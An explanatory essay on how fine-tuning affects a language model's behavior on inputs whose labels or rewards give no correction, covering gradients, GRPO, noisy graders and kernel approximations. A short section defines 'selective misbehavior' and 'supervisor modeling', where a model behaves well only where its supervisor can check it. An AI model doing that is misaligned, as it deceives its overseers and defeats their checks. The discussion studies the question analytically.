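# What determines a fine-tuned model's behavior on inputs that training does not correct

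## How fine-tuning corrects a model

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. Developers use it to turn a general language model into an assistant, a programmer or a grader. A person or an automated system scores the model's answers, and training corrects the model by making better-scoring answers more likely. This correction never covers every input. Some inputs have no labels, and others have labels that are unrelated to which answer is better. The causes of the model's behavior on these inputs include what it learned before fine-tuning and what it learned from inputs with good labels.

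Fine-tuning usually starts from a pretrained language model, which has been trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the words so far. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on fine-tuning methods, compares a pretrained model with a fine-tuned one on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, executive orders and the numbering of calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, also named Bush but stopped after two sentences. The behavior a model brings from earlier training, together with its readiness to learn some behaviors more easily than others, is called its *pretrained prior*.

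### From a label to an update

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, determine those probabilities. Training needs a measure of how badly the current weights do. That measure is the loss, a single number that falls as the outputs improve by the standard of the training data. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Training moves the weights a small distance the opposite way:

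θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

In supervised fine-tuning, a person or another model writes a good answer to a prompt as a demonstration. The loss on each token of that answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model being trained gives it. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61, and an update that raises the probability to 0.25 lowers the loss to 1.39. Pretraining uses the same loss, as Lambert points out. Fine-tuning uses different data, leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss, and typically has a learning rate ten to a hundred times smaller.

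Preference training starts from comparisons. A labeler sees two or more answers to one prompt and ranks them. In the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, the comparisons train a separate reward model, a network that gives a score r(x, y) to answer y for prompt x. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ the loss is

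L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, does without the reward model. In place of each score it puts β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that a frozen earlier copy gives it, and β is a constant. The gradient then changes the language model directly.

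In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and each answer earns a number, the reward. The number can come from a reward model or, for code, from a program that runs the answer against tests. The update has the form

Δθ ∝ A(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)

The gradient term is the direction that makes answer y more likely. The advantage, A, sets the size of the step and whether it goes along that direction or against it. A common way to compute A is to take an answer's reward and subtract the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model writes four programs, and each earns a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If two pass, each passing program has an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and each failing one has 0 − 2/3 = −2/3, so the update shifts probability from the failures to the passes. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and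 the reward for that prompt contributes nothing to the update.

A *corrective gradient* is an update, computed from an input's own label or reward, that makes better behavior on that input more likely. All three methods supply corrective gradients when the supervisor (the person, model or program that provides the labels or rewards) can tell better behavior from worse. No term in their formulas depends on whether the supervisor can make this distinction, so an arbitrary preference between two programs enters the loss exactly as an expert's would.

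### The KL penalty

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and hard optimization against it can yield text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore often add a *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Training then maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

so that the model pays for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model π₀, and a larger β raises the price. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token, with the supervised model from the previous stage as the reference.

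The penalty matters for inputs that training does not correct. Lambert derives the optimal solution of this objective, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the exponential is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving π₀. On a training prompt with a flat reward, the penalty therefore pulls the model back toward its old behavior, whether good or bad. Training estimates the penalty only on answers to its own prompts, so the penalty exerts no such pull on other prompts. Lambert reports that developers of reasoning models often omit the penalty, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as examples.

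### A reviewer who reads Python but not Rust

Suppose a company hires one reviewer to fine-tune a pretrained model that writes programs in Python and Rust. She can tell a working Python program from a broken one, but she cannot read Rust. When she is shown two Python programs, she picks the better one. When the programs are in Rust, she either skips the comparison or picks one for reasons unrelated to whether it works.

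The Python prompts are *checked inputs*, meaning that their training signal distinguishes better from worse behavior. The Rust prompts are *unchecked inputs* because they have no training signal or one that doesn't make this distinction. An input can become unchecked in several ways, which have different effects. "Unchecked" describes only the training signal, so a researcher could still measure the quality of the Rust code with a test suite, and experiments on the subject depend on such measurements.

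Training can check an input for one property but not another. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (2023) describes a model fine-tuned on Racket, a less common language, using examples derived from Python code. Afterwards, the model wrote correct Racket much more often, but its score for good Racket style fell from 89.5% to 85.2%.

No part of the network belongs to Python alone. One set of weights produces both languages, so each update that the reviewer's Python choices cause also changes the function that writes Rust. For a single small step the effect has a simple form. Let g(Python) be the gradient of the loss on a Python prompt, and g(Rust) the gradient that a competent Rust reviewer's labels would have produced. Training never computes g(Rust), but it exists as a mathematical object, and after a step on the Python prompt the Rust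 loss changes by approximately

−η g(Python) · g(Rust)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the model's Rust improves, even without Rust labels. If they are perpendicular, its Rust doesn't change, and if they point in opposing directions, it gets worse. This approximation holds for one step. Both gradients change over thousands of steps, so the total effect can be an improvement or a decline.

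### Three outcomes on unchecked inputs

After the reviewer's work, the model's Rust can be better than, the same as, or worse than that of the *starting model*, which is the model just before this fine-tuning. The Rust can improve through *transfer*, the change that training on checked inputs causes on other inputs. It can also stay the same while the Python improves, or get worse, which is called *drift*.

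The effect of fine-tuning has to be measured against the starting model, as an example with invented numbers shows. A hypothetical model solves 50% of Python problems and 40% of Rust problems, and fine-tuning raises its Python score to 80%. Its Rust score might then be 60%, 40% or 30%. In all three cases the model is worse at Rust than at Python, and the gap is wider than the original ten points, even if its Rust score rose to 60%.

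All three outcomes can occur in one model. StarCoderBase, an open code model, learned from many programming languages, and its developers then trained it further on Python and named the result StarCoder. Their paper, *StarCoder* (2023), gives the share of benchmark problems that each version solved in a single attempt:

| Language | StarCoderBase | StarCoder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.35 | 33.57 | +3.22 |
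| Swift | 16.74 | 22.74 | +6.00 |
| TypeScript | 32.15 | 32.29 | +0.14 |
| Rust | 24.46 | 21.84 | −2.62 |
| Ruby | 17.25 | 1.24 | −16.01 |

Swift improved more than Python, though the training data contained no Swift, and the developers could only speculate about why. Ruby's drop is far too large to be noise, but Rust's could be. Rust's drop amounts to roughly four of the benchmark's 160 or so problems, and the same paper found that success on individual problems in R varied widely between checkpoints of one training run.

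Although more than 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English, Ouyang and colleagues found in what they call a qualitative probe that it followed instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, more readily than GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from. But the reinforcement learning used in fine-tuning also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the run reversed much of the decline.

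How well a correction spreads to other inputs depends heavily on the state of the model when the correction begins. In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning to solve programming problems in one language, then tested it in Go, PHP and Ruby. Training in the tested language helped steadily, while training in a different language helped little and sometimes did harm. They then changed only the supervised stage before the reinforcement learning, keeping the number of programs and the set of problems fixed. One version saw solutions in a single language, another saw eight languages with a different set of problems in each, and a third saw the same problems solved in all eight. When the reinforcement learning used C++, the third version transferred best to Go, PHP and Ruby, none of which had appeared in its supervised code. Even for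 one base model, then, whether correction in one language spreads to another depends on the supervised training that came before it.

### The weak-to-strong setting

If a company's reviewer cannot read Rust, the company can hire one who can. Correction is harder when no available person can judge the work. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no human could reliably tell is safe to run. To study this problem in advance, the OpenAI team used a small model in place of the human.

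Their procedure has become the standard one. A small pretrained model learns a task from correct answers and becomes the weak supervisor. It then labels fresh examples, making mistakes as it goes. A much larger pretrained model, the student, fine-tunes on those labels. A second copy of the large model fine-tunes on correct answers and supplies a ceiling. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

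PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

With a supervisor at 60% accuracy, a student at 75% and a ceiling at 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would score 0. Copying is the training objective. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines the student's weights as those that minimize the average loss between its predictions and the supervisor's.

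Students nevertheless beat their supervisors in nearly every setting that Burns and colleagues tried. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap under a supervisor of roughly GPT-2's ability. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to above 40% when the two models were close in size. It was typically only about 10% for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues favor the explanation that the student already had good representations of the task from pretraining, and the labels only had to bring them out. One of their experiments supports this well. They kept the same supervisors but added a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, even against the label. When the two models differed most in size, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks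 from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The students did copy some errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the gap in size between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy on the chatbot task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical result consistent with this pattern. In one regime it analyzes, the student improves on its supervisor only if the number of weak labels lies within a bounded interval.

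The Python reviewer's case is similar to weak supervision but not identical. A weak supervisor labels every example, and its consistent errors train the student toward the worse answer, which can do more damage than having no label. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a remedy in which a small network predicts which weak labels are correct, and the student trains only on the labels that the network rates as trustworthy. The method in effect removes the suspect labels and relies on transfer to cover those examples. Burns and colleagues also mention an easy-to-hard variant, with reliable labels on easy examples and none on hard ones, which is closer to the reviewer's case. They warn that their students' pretraining text already contained human-level work on such tasks, which may have made the knowledge unusually easy to bring out.

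### Two questions about the Rust

What determines how the model writes Rust, given that no Rust label favored a working program over a broken one? And if it writes worse Rust than Python, does that show that the model has learned which code the reviewer cannot read?

*Supervisor modeling* means that a model represents what its supervisor can detect and uses that representation to choose its behavior. *Selective misbehavior* means good behavior on checked inputs and bad behavior on unchecked ones, whatever the cause. The literature does not always distinguish the two. For instance, Yang and colleagues use the term "weak-to-strong deception" for failures in cases where the student has knowledge and its supervisor has none.

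A performance gap between the languages is weak evidence of supervisor modeling, because such gaps are common even when there is no supervisor to model. StarCoderBase was already about six points worse at Rust than at Python before its extra training. That training consisted of Python code, with no reviewer choosing between the model's answers in either language, and afterwards the gap was nearly twelve points.

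## Ways an input can go uncorrected

A model's Rust code can go uncorrected in several ways when its reviewer cannot read Rust. Her company might include no Rust prompts in training. If it includes them, she might skip the comparisons, approve every program, or choose at random. These choices produce different updates to the model, and only some of them allow correction to resume if its Rust later gets worse.

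| Situation | Update from the input's own label or reward | If the model gets worse on the input |
|---|---|---|
| The input is never in training | None | Nothing corrects it |
| The label is missing or masked | None | Nothing corrects it |
| The loss is near zero | Tiny | The loss rises and correction resumes |
| All sampled answers earn the same reward | None, if training compares answers with each other | Correction resumes only if the grader can tell the answers apart |
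| The reward is random | Nonzero almost every time, zero on average | Nothing corrects it |
| The model never samples the better answer | None toward the better answer | Correction can only choose among the answers it does sample |
| The label favors the worse answer | Toward the worse answer | Training reinforces the decline |

### Missing labels and finished corrections

An input outside the training set has no loss and therefore no gradient, so only updates from other inputs can change the model's behavior on it. The same is true of an unlabeled example if the training program leaves it out of the loss, which engineers call masking. Masking can also cover part of an answer. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) restarts a model from a promising partial solution to a hard math problem and computes the loss only on the tokens the model writes after that point. The partial solution affects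 what the model writes next, but training does not teach the model to reproduce it.

An answer cut off by the length limit has no result to grade, so its label is missing rather than zero. If the grading program still scores it 0 and finished answers 1, training makes the unfinished answer less likely, however good its reasoning was. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that this penalty acts as noise in the reward. Masking such answers, so that they don't affect training, helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long.

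When the loss on an input is near zero, the label still applies but produces little correction. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the labeled token's raw score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient's size is 0.8 when p is 0.2, and 0.01 when p is 0.99. If updates from other inputs push p back down to 0.5, the size rises to 0.5, and training raises p again when it next uses the example. The input therefore remains a checked input. However, a low loss shows only that the model agrees with the label, which may be bad.

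### Eight identical rewards

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, computes advantages much as in the earlier example of four programs, but it subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation, s:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

Suppose the model writes eight answers and each earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 0, so the advantage of each answer is (1 − 1)/0, which is undefined. Some programs set the advantage to zero in this case. Others add a small constant δ to the denominator, and *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that the result is the same: (1 − 1)/(0 + δ) = 0. The advantages are also zero when all eight rewards are 0.

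Hu and colleagues trace how zero advantages affect the rest of the GRPO calculation. GRPO multiplies each advantage by a ratio, the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. It also clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1 to discourage large updates from one batch of answers. Zero times any ratio is zero, so the reward contributes no gradient at any setting of the weights. Only a KL penalty, if the developers use one, can contribute a gradient. The penalty's gradient is zero while the model matches its reference, so it has an effect only after other updates have moved the model.

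Changing one of the eight rewards from 1 to 0 restores a large update. The average becomes 7/8 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the failing answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each passing answer gets 0.38. The absolute values of the advantages add up to 5.3, compared with 8 for an even split, the highest possible total. Pass-or-fail rewards in a group of eight therefore produce either no reward update or a fairly strong one.

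Groups with identical rewards are common. Koyluoglu (2026) notes in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* that if the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G answers has identical rewards with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight answers, that is under 1% when p is 0.5 and 43% when p is 0.9. Before any training, the small model Qwen3-1.7B got all eight answers right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of 37,970 math prompts. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that up to 80% of prompts gave no gradient when they trained models to call software tools.

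The grader in these examples can usually tell right from wrong, and the rewards are identical because the model always succeeds or always fails. If the model begins to fail on a prompt it used to solve, the rewards differ again and correction resumes. Liu and colleagues found that a prompt solved on every attempt in one pass through the data usually stayed solved in the next, with a probability above 0.8 for most of training. They skip such prompts for a pass or two to save computation, which also delays correction on the few that the model has started to fail. By contrast, a reviewer who approves every Rust program gives identical rewards whatever the model writes, so correction would not resume even if the model's Rust got worse.

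### The experiment on 190 MATH problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests what happens when every reward group is flat. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small math model, attempted problems from the MATH competition dataset 512 times each, and the researchers kept 190 that it solved either every time or never. They then trained the model on these problems with GRPO and tracked the average advantage, the model's accuracy and its KL divergence from its starting version, using the full MATH dataset for comparison. The paper's standard settings were eight answers per prompt and a small KL penalty (β = 0.001).

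The advantage signal vanished on the 190 problems, and the KL penalty dominated the updates. The researchers conclude that such problems mainly limit how far the model moves from its starting version and do not improve its ability. This agrees with the derivation, but the paper only plots KL divergence and accuracy, without giving figures for the size of either effect.

The design also leaves some room for doubt. A problem the model solved 512 times in a row could still have a failure rate of about 0.6%, so an occasional group of eight may have had mixed rewards. Average advantage is a weak measure of the signal, because positive and negative advantages largely cancel in mixed groups too. The set combines problems the model always solved with ones it never solved, so it cannot show whether the two kinds behave differently.

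### Constant and random rewards

Identical rewards cancel in GRPO because it subtracts the group's average, which serves as a baseline. REINFORCE, an older method, has no baseline in its plain form and multiplies the gradient by the reward itself:

Δθ = η r ∇ log π(y|x)

If every answer earns 1, each update makes the sampled answer more likely, whatever it is. The expected update is still zero. Averaging over the model's answers gives

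Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, use this identity to show that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged.

Training can change a model even when the expected update is zero. Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and one number, z, controls the split. Sampling A raises z by 0.2η, and sampling B lowers it by 0.8η. A comes up four times as often but moves z a quarter as far, so the movements cancel on average. In any single run they cancel only roughly. After T updates, z is typically about 0.4η√T from where it started, as long as the probabilities stay near their starting values.

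A coin-flip reward also has an expected gradient of zero, for a related reason. The coin is independent of the answer, so the average of the product splits into a product of averages:

E[A ∇ log π(y|x)] = E[A] · E[∇ log π(y|x)] = 0

In an example from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, which GRPO converts to advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1, whichever answers are correct. The paper also proves that such a reward carries no information about correctness. Changing the standard of correctness would not change the possible training runs or their probabilities.

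The individual updates, however, are far from zero. Eight fair coins all land the same way less than 1% of the time, so more than 99% of groups of eight produce an update. A reviewer who approves every Rust program and one who tosses a coin give equally little information about the code. Under GRPO, though, constant approval doesn't change the weights, while random approval changes them at almost every step. Mao and colleagues found that random rewards can even raise some models' accuracy.

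The zero average holds only before clipping, which removes some updates depending on how far an answer's probability has already moved and in which direction. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses random rewards to isolate this effect and reports that the lower limit makes a model's answers more varied, while the upper limit makes them less varied. Behavior can shift systematically even without clipping. In simulations of a model with two answers, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that random rewards made the answers more varied if the model began with a strong preference for one. When A already has a probability of 0.99, moving z down lowers that probability more than an equal move up raises it.

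### Answers the model never samples

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes. If a model is being trained to write programs and none of them work, even a perfect grader has no success to reinforce. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows in a mathematical model of GRPO that an answer with zero initial probability stays at zero. Real language models give most answers some tiny probability, so whether a correct answer is ever rewarded depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a working program, about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts will contain one.

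Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never found a correct path with any of the four reinforcement learning methods they tried, three of which were meant to help when successes are rare. All four methods worked on a graph with three branches of three nodes each, which the model could already solve about 20% of the time. Adding five-by-five graphs to the training data eventually let the model solve the ten-by-ten graphs, with no change to the algorithm.

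Supervised fine-tuning does not have this limitation, because a demonstration provides the better answer even when the model is very unlikely to write it. The gradient p − 1 is largest in magnitude when p is close to zero.

### Miscorrection

A label can also favor the worse answer. Suppose the reviewer likes Rust programs with tidy names and confident comments, and she picks one that doesn't compile over a plainer one that works. Training on her choice makes the broken program more likely. This is *miscorrection*, a training signal that favors the error. More labels of the same kind reinforce the error, whereas a missing correction leaves the model's behavior to other influences.

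*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* includes a case that contrasts with the 190 flat problems. The researchers trained the same small model on a single geometry problem that should have taken several steps of reasoning. The grader checked only the final answer, so it rewarded the model for writing the number alone. Over 58 training steps, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on 500 standard MATH problems fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Training on one problem is an extreme case, since no other problem could offset the grader's fault. The grader scored the number correctly but also reinforced skipping the reasoning. A single reward can therefore correct one property of an answer while worsening another.

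### A grader that is right 55% of the time

Whether a poor grader supplies weak correction, no correction or miscorrection depends on more than its accuracy. Rad and colleagues use a measure called Youden's index:

J = (share of right answers it accepts) − (share of wrong answers it accepts)

The expected update favors right answers if J is positive and wrong answers if J is negative. If J is zero, it favors neither. Three invented graders of Rust programs, each right 55% of the time, fall on different sides of this line:

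| Share of programs that work | Working programs accepted | Broken programs accepted | J | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 55% | 45% | 0.10 | Weak correction |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0 | Missing correction |
| 80% | 65% | 85% | −0.20 | Miscorrection |

The grader with a J of 0.10 only barely makes the Rust prompts checked inputs. On average, it rewards working programs 0.1 more than broken ones, but individual rewards vary by about 0.5. It would have to grade roughly 200 programs of each kind before that difference was twice the noise, so any single update could easily push the model in the wrong direction.

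Rad and colleagues theorize that a positive J changes how fast a model learns but not where learning ends. Their experiments on Python programs reproduced the predicted switch from learning to unlearning at J = 0. Training runs are finite, however, and noise can lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi report that, with J at 0.3, the scores in those experiments were 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

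Their survey also describes a study that reversed the rewards on 40% of its math questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the 500-problem MATH test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. The reversed questions miscorrected the model, but the other 60% evidently outweighed them. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, where J would be 0.4, so a positive J does not guarantee learning in practice.

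A grader with a good average J can still miscorrect particular inputs, rewarding errors on the tasks where its tests are weakest. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines test suites that accept too many programs but still separate right from wrong overall. Close to half of the reward they gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, and those programs were concentrated on particular tasks.

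## How correction spreads from checked to unchecked inputs

The dot product g(Python) · g(Rust) estimates how one Python update changes the Rust loss, but computing it requires a Rust label, because the loss compares the model's answer with a label. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) studies fine-tuning with a formula for the change in the model's prediction. This formula needs a label only for the training input. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), derives the formula step by step.

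### One update on one input

Let x be a checked input with label y, and let x′ be an unchecked input. A language model first gives every possible next token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Write z(x) for the list of raw scores at x. A training step on x moves the weights by

Δθ = −η ∇L(x, y)

If the step is small, the log-probabilities at x′ change by approximately their own gradient times this movement:

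Δ log π(x′) ≈ ∇ log π(x′) · Δθ

The weights affect both the probabilities and the loss only through the raw scores. The chain rule therefore splits each gradient into two parts: how the scores depend on the weights, and how the log-probabilities or the loss depend on the scores. Multiplying everything out and grouping the parts gives

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η M(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

Ren writes A where this formula has M, and calls the result the AKG decomposition.

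G is the error signal at the checked input. For cross-entropy loss, its entry for the labeled token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and its entry for any other token is that token's probability. Once the model fits a checked input, all the entries are near zero, so that input has little further influence on other inputs. In reinforcement learning, the error signal is multiplied by the advantage. If GRPO samples eight responses to a prompt and all get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so there is no correction to spread to other inputs.

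K measures how similar the two inputs are to the model. Each of its entries is the dot product of two gradients, one for a raw score at x′ and one for a raw score at x:

K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ

An entry is large and positive when the two scores depend on the same weights in the same way. This table of dot products, which is computed without labels, is the *empirical neural tangent kernel*. It is called "empirical" because it comes from an actual network's current weights rather than from the theory of infinitely wide networks.

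M describes how movable the prediction at x′ is. It turns a change in raw scores into a change in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the current probabilities. A small example shows its effect. Suppose there are only two possible answers, right and wrong, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.2 at x. Let K be 0.5 between matching scores and 0 between different ones, and let η be 0.1. One step then raises the right answer's raw score at x′ by 0.04 and lowers the wrong answer's by 0.04. What this does to the probabilities depends on where they started:

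| Probability of the right answer at x′ | Change in its log-probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.080 | 0.0011 |
| 0.2 | +0.064 | 0.213 |
| 0.99 | +0.0008 | 0.9908 |

The probability of an unlikely answer grows by the largest factor but remains low, so transfer from Python alone may take many steps to make a very rare Rust answer common enough to notice.

Ren demonstrates the formula on a network that reads handwritten digits. After one update on an image of a 4, with the learning rate set high to make the effect visible, the network's predictions for an image of a 0 barely changed. But for an image of a 9, which looks more like a 4, the update raised the probability of the wrong answer, "4".

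Correcting a model's Python code can also change the Rust code it writes. An update that favors checking for an empty list before reading its first element could prevent a crash in both languages, while one that favors Python's syntax would break a Rust program. Ren and Sutherland offer a related explanation for some false statements by fine-tuned models, which they call hypothetical. They suggest that a model that has learned the answer to one question may use facts or phrases from it when answering another.

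Longer answers complicate the calculation because the effective input for each token is the prompt plus all the tokens before it. One training answer therefore amounts to many training inputs whose effects add up. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) notes this problem and avoids it by analyzing only the first token. The formula also leaves out terms that grow with the square of the learning rate. Ren argues that these terms are negligible for a single small step but acknowledges that they can matter over a long training run.

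### The fully trained limit

Thousands of updates are hard to add up if K changes after each one. The sum has an exact answer for a *linearized model*, which replaces the network with its straight-line approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f is a single number, such as a score for a program, and f₀ is the starting model. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation to analyze fine-tuning. The approximation's gradients never change, so K stays fixed.

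Suppose gradient descent trains the linearized model on checked inputs X with labels y, using squared loss. Each step moves the weights along the gradients of the checked inputs, so the total movement is some weighted sum of those gradients, with a list of coefficients a. At the end of training every checked prediction equals its label, which requires K(X, X) a = y − f₀(X). Solving for a and substituting it into the prediction at x′ gives

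f(x′) = f₀(x′) + K(x′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

The last factor is the starting model's errors on the checked inputs. K(x′, X) applies those errors to x′ in proportion to its similarity to each checked input, and the inverse in the middle adjusts for overlap among the checked inputs. The formula assumes that the inverse exists and that the learning rate is small enough for training to converge.

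With one checked input the matrices become ordinary numbers. Let its label be 1, let the starting value be 0.2 on both inputs, and let K(x, x) = 1. The starting error is 0.8, so the unchecked value ends at 0.2 + 0.8 K(x′, x):

| Similarity K(x′, x) | Checked value after training | Unchecked value after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

A value of −0.2 is possible because a linear model's output, unlike a probability, can be any number. The result agrees with the one-step formula. With a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, the first step at a similarity of 0.5 moves the checked value from 0.2 to 0.28 and the unchecked value from 0.2 to 0.24. Each later step is nine-tenths as large as the last, so the steps at the unchecked input add up to 0.4.

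The formula does not include the correct value at x′. A similarity of 0.5 reduces the error there from 0.8 to 0.4 if the correct value is 1, but raises it from 0.2 to 0.6 if the correct value is 0. High similarity makes the unchecked prediction follow the checked one, and whether that helps depends on whether both predictions need the same change.

A second checked input helps most if it differs from the first. Suppose both have a label of 1 and a starting value of 0.2, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to x′. The unchecked value rises to 1.0 if the two checked inputs have perpendicular gradients, but only to about 0.62 if they are near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9, which is hardly more than with one checked input. A reviewer who labels a thousand versions of the same Python exercise may therefore improve the model's Rust code less than one who labels a smaller but more varied set.

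Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also add a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², for moving the weights away from their starting values. In the example with one checked input, if λ is 0.5 and the loss is the full squared error, the checked value ends at 0.84 and the unchecked value, which has a similarity of 0.5 to it, ends at 0.52. Unlike a KL penalty on the training prompts, this penalty limits changes to the model's behavior on every input, so it limits both helpful and harmful transfer.

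### How well the approximation fits language models

The limit formula depends on K staying nearly fixed, which theory guarantees for sufficiently wide networks with a suitable random start and a small learning rate. Language models have finite width and start fine-tuning from pretrained weights. Developers usually train them with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update using the history of its gradients. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the formula describes their fine-tuning.

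Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested how well a kernel describes the fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. For each task, they checked whether the kernel alone did about as well as fine-tuning, whether the linearized model captured at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same during training. Eight tasks consistently met all three conditions. On one of them, judging the sentiment of movie reviews from 16 examples per label, fine-tuning reached 89.0% accuracy and the kernel reached 88.3%.

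Five tasks consistently failed. On one that sorts questions by type, the kernel reached 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues suggest that these tasks had poorly designed prompts. According to their theory, the approximation works best when the prompt turns a task into the kind of blank-filling the model practiced in pretraining, so the model needs to change only slightly. On a news-sorting task, the kernel performed well, but the most accurate fine-tuning run used a larger learning rate and no longer followed the kernel approximation. They chose the thresholds for passing by hand, so the count of eight passing tasks is approximate.

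The choice of optimizer also affects how correction spreads. Early in training, Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient entry. Malladi and colleagues derive a different kernel for this stage, which replaces the training input's gradient with the signs of its entries. Late in training, according to work they cite, no fixed kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

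Staying close to the starting weights should make the linear approximation more accurate, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove a bound supporting this for squared loss and plain gradient descent. Their experiments, also on RoBERTa-base, partly support it. On movie-review sentiment, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and its linearized version was 0.540 without the weight penalty and 0.433 with λ = 10, at almost the same accuracy. Raising λ to 50 reduced the divergence to 0.320 but lowered accuracy by about two points. Very weak penalties increased the divergence, which was 0.578 at λ = 0.1.

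RoBERTa-base has about 125 million weights, far fewer than current language models, and these experiments train it to classify short texts. Evidence on larger generative models is more limited. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) presents a test on LLaMA-3-8B in support of its kernel theory, but its results are for a regime that concerns the model's output head, the part that turns internal activity into token scores. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland confirmed, for language models, the weaker assumption that an example's relative influence on other inputs stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

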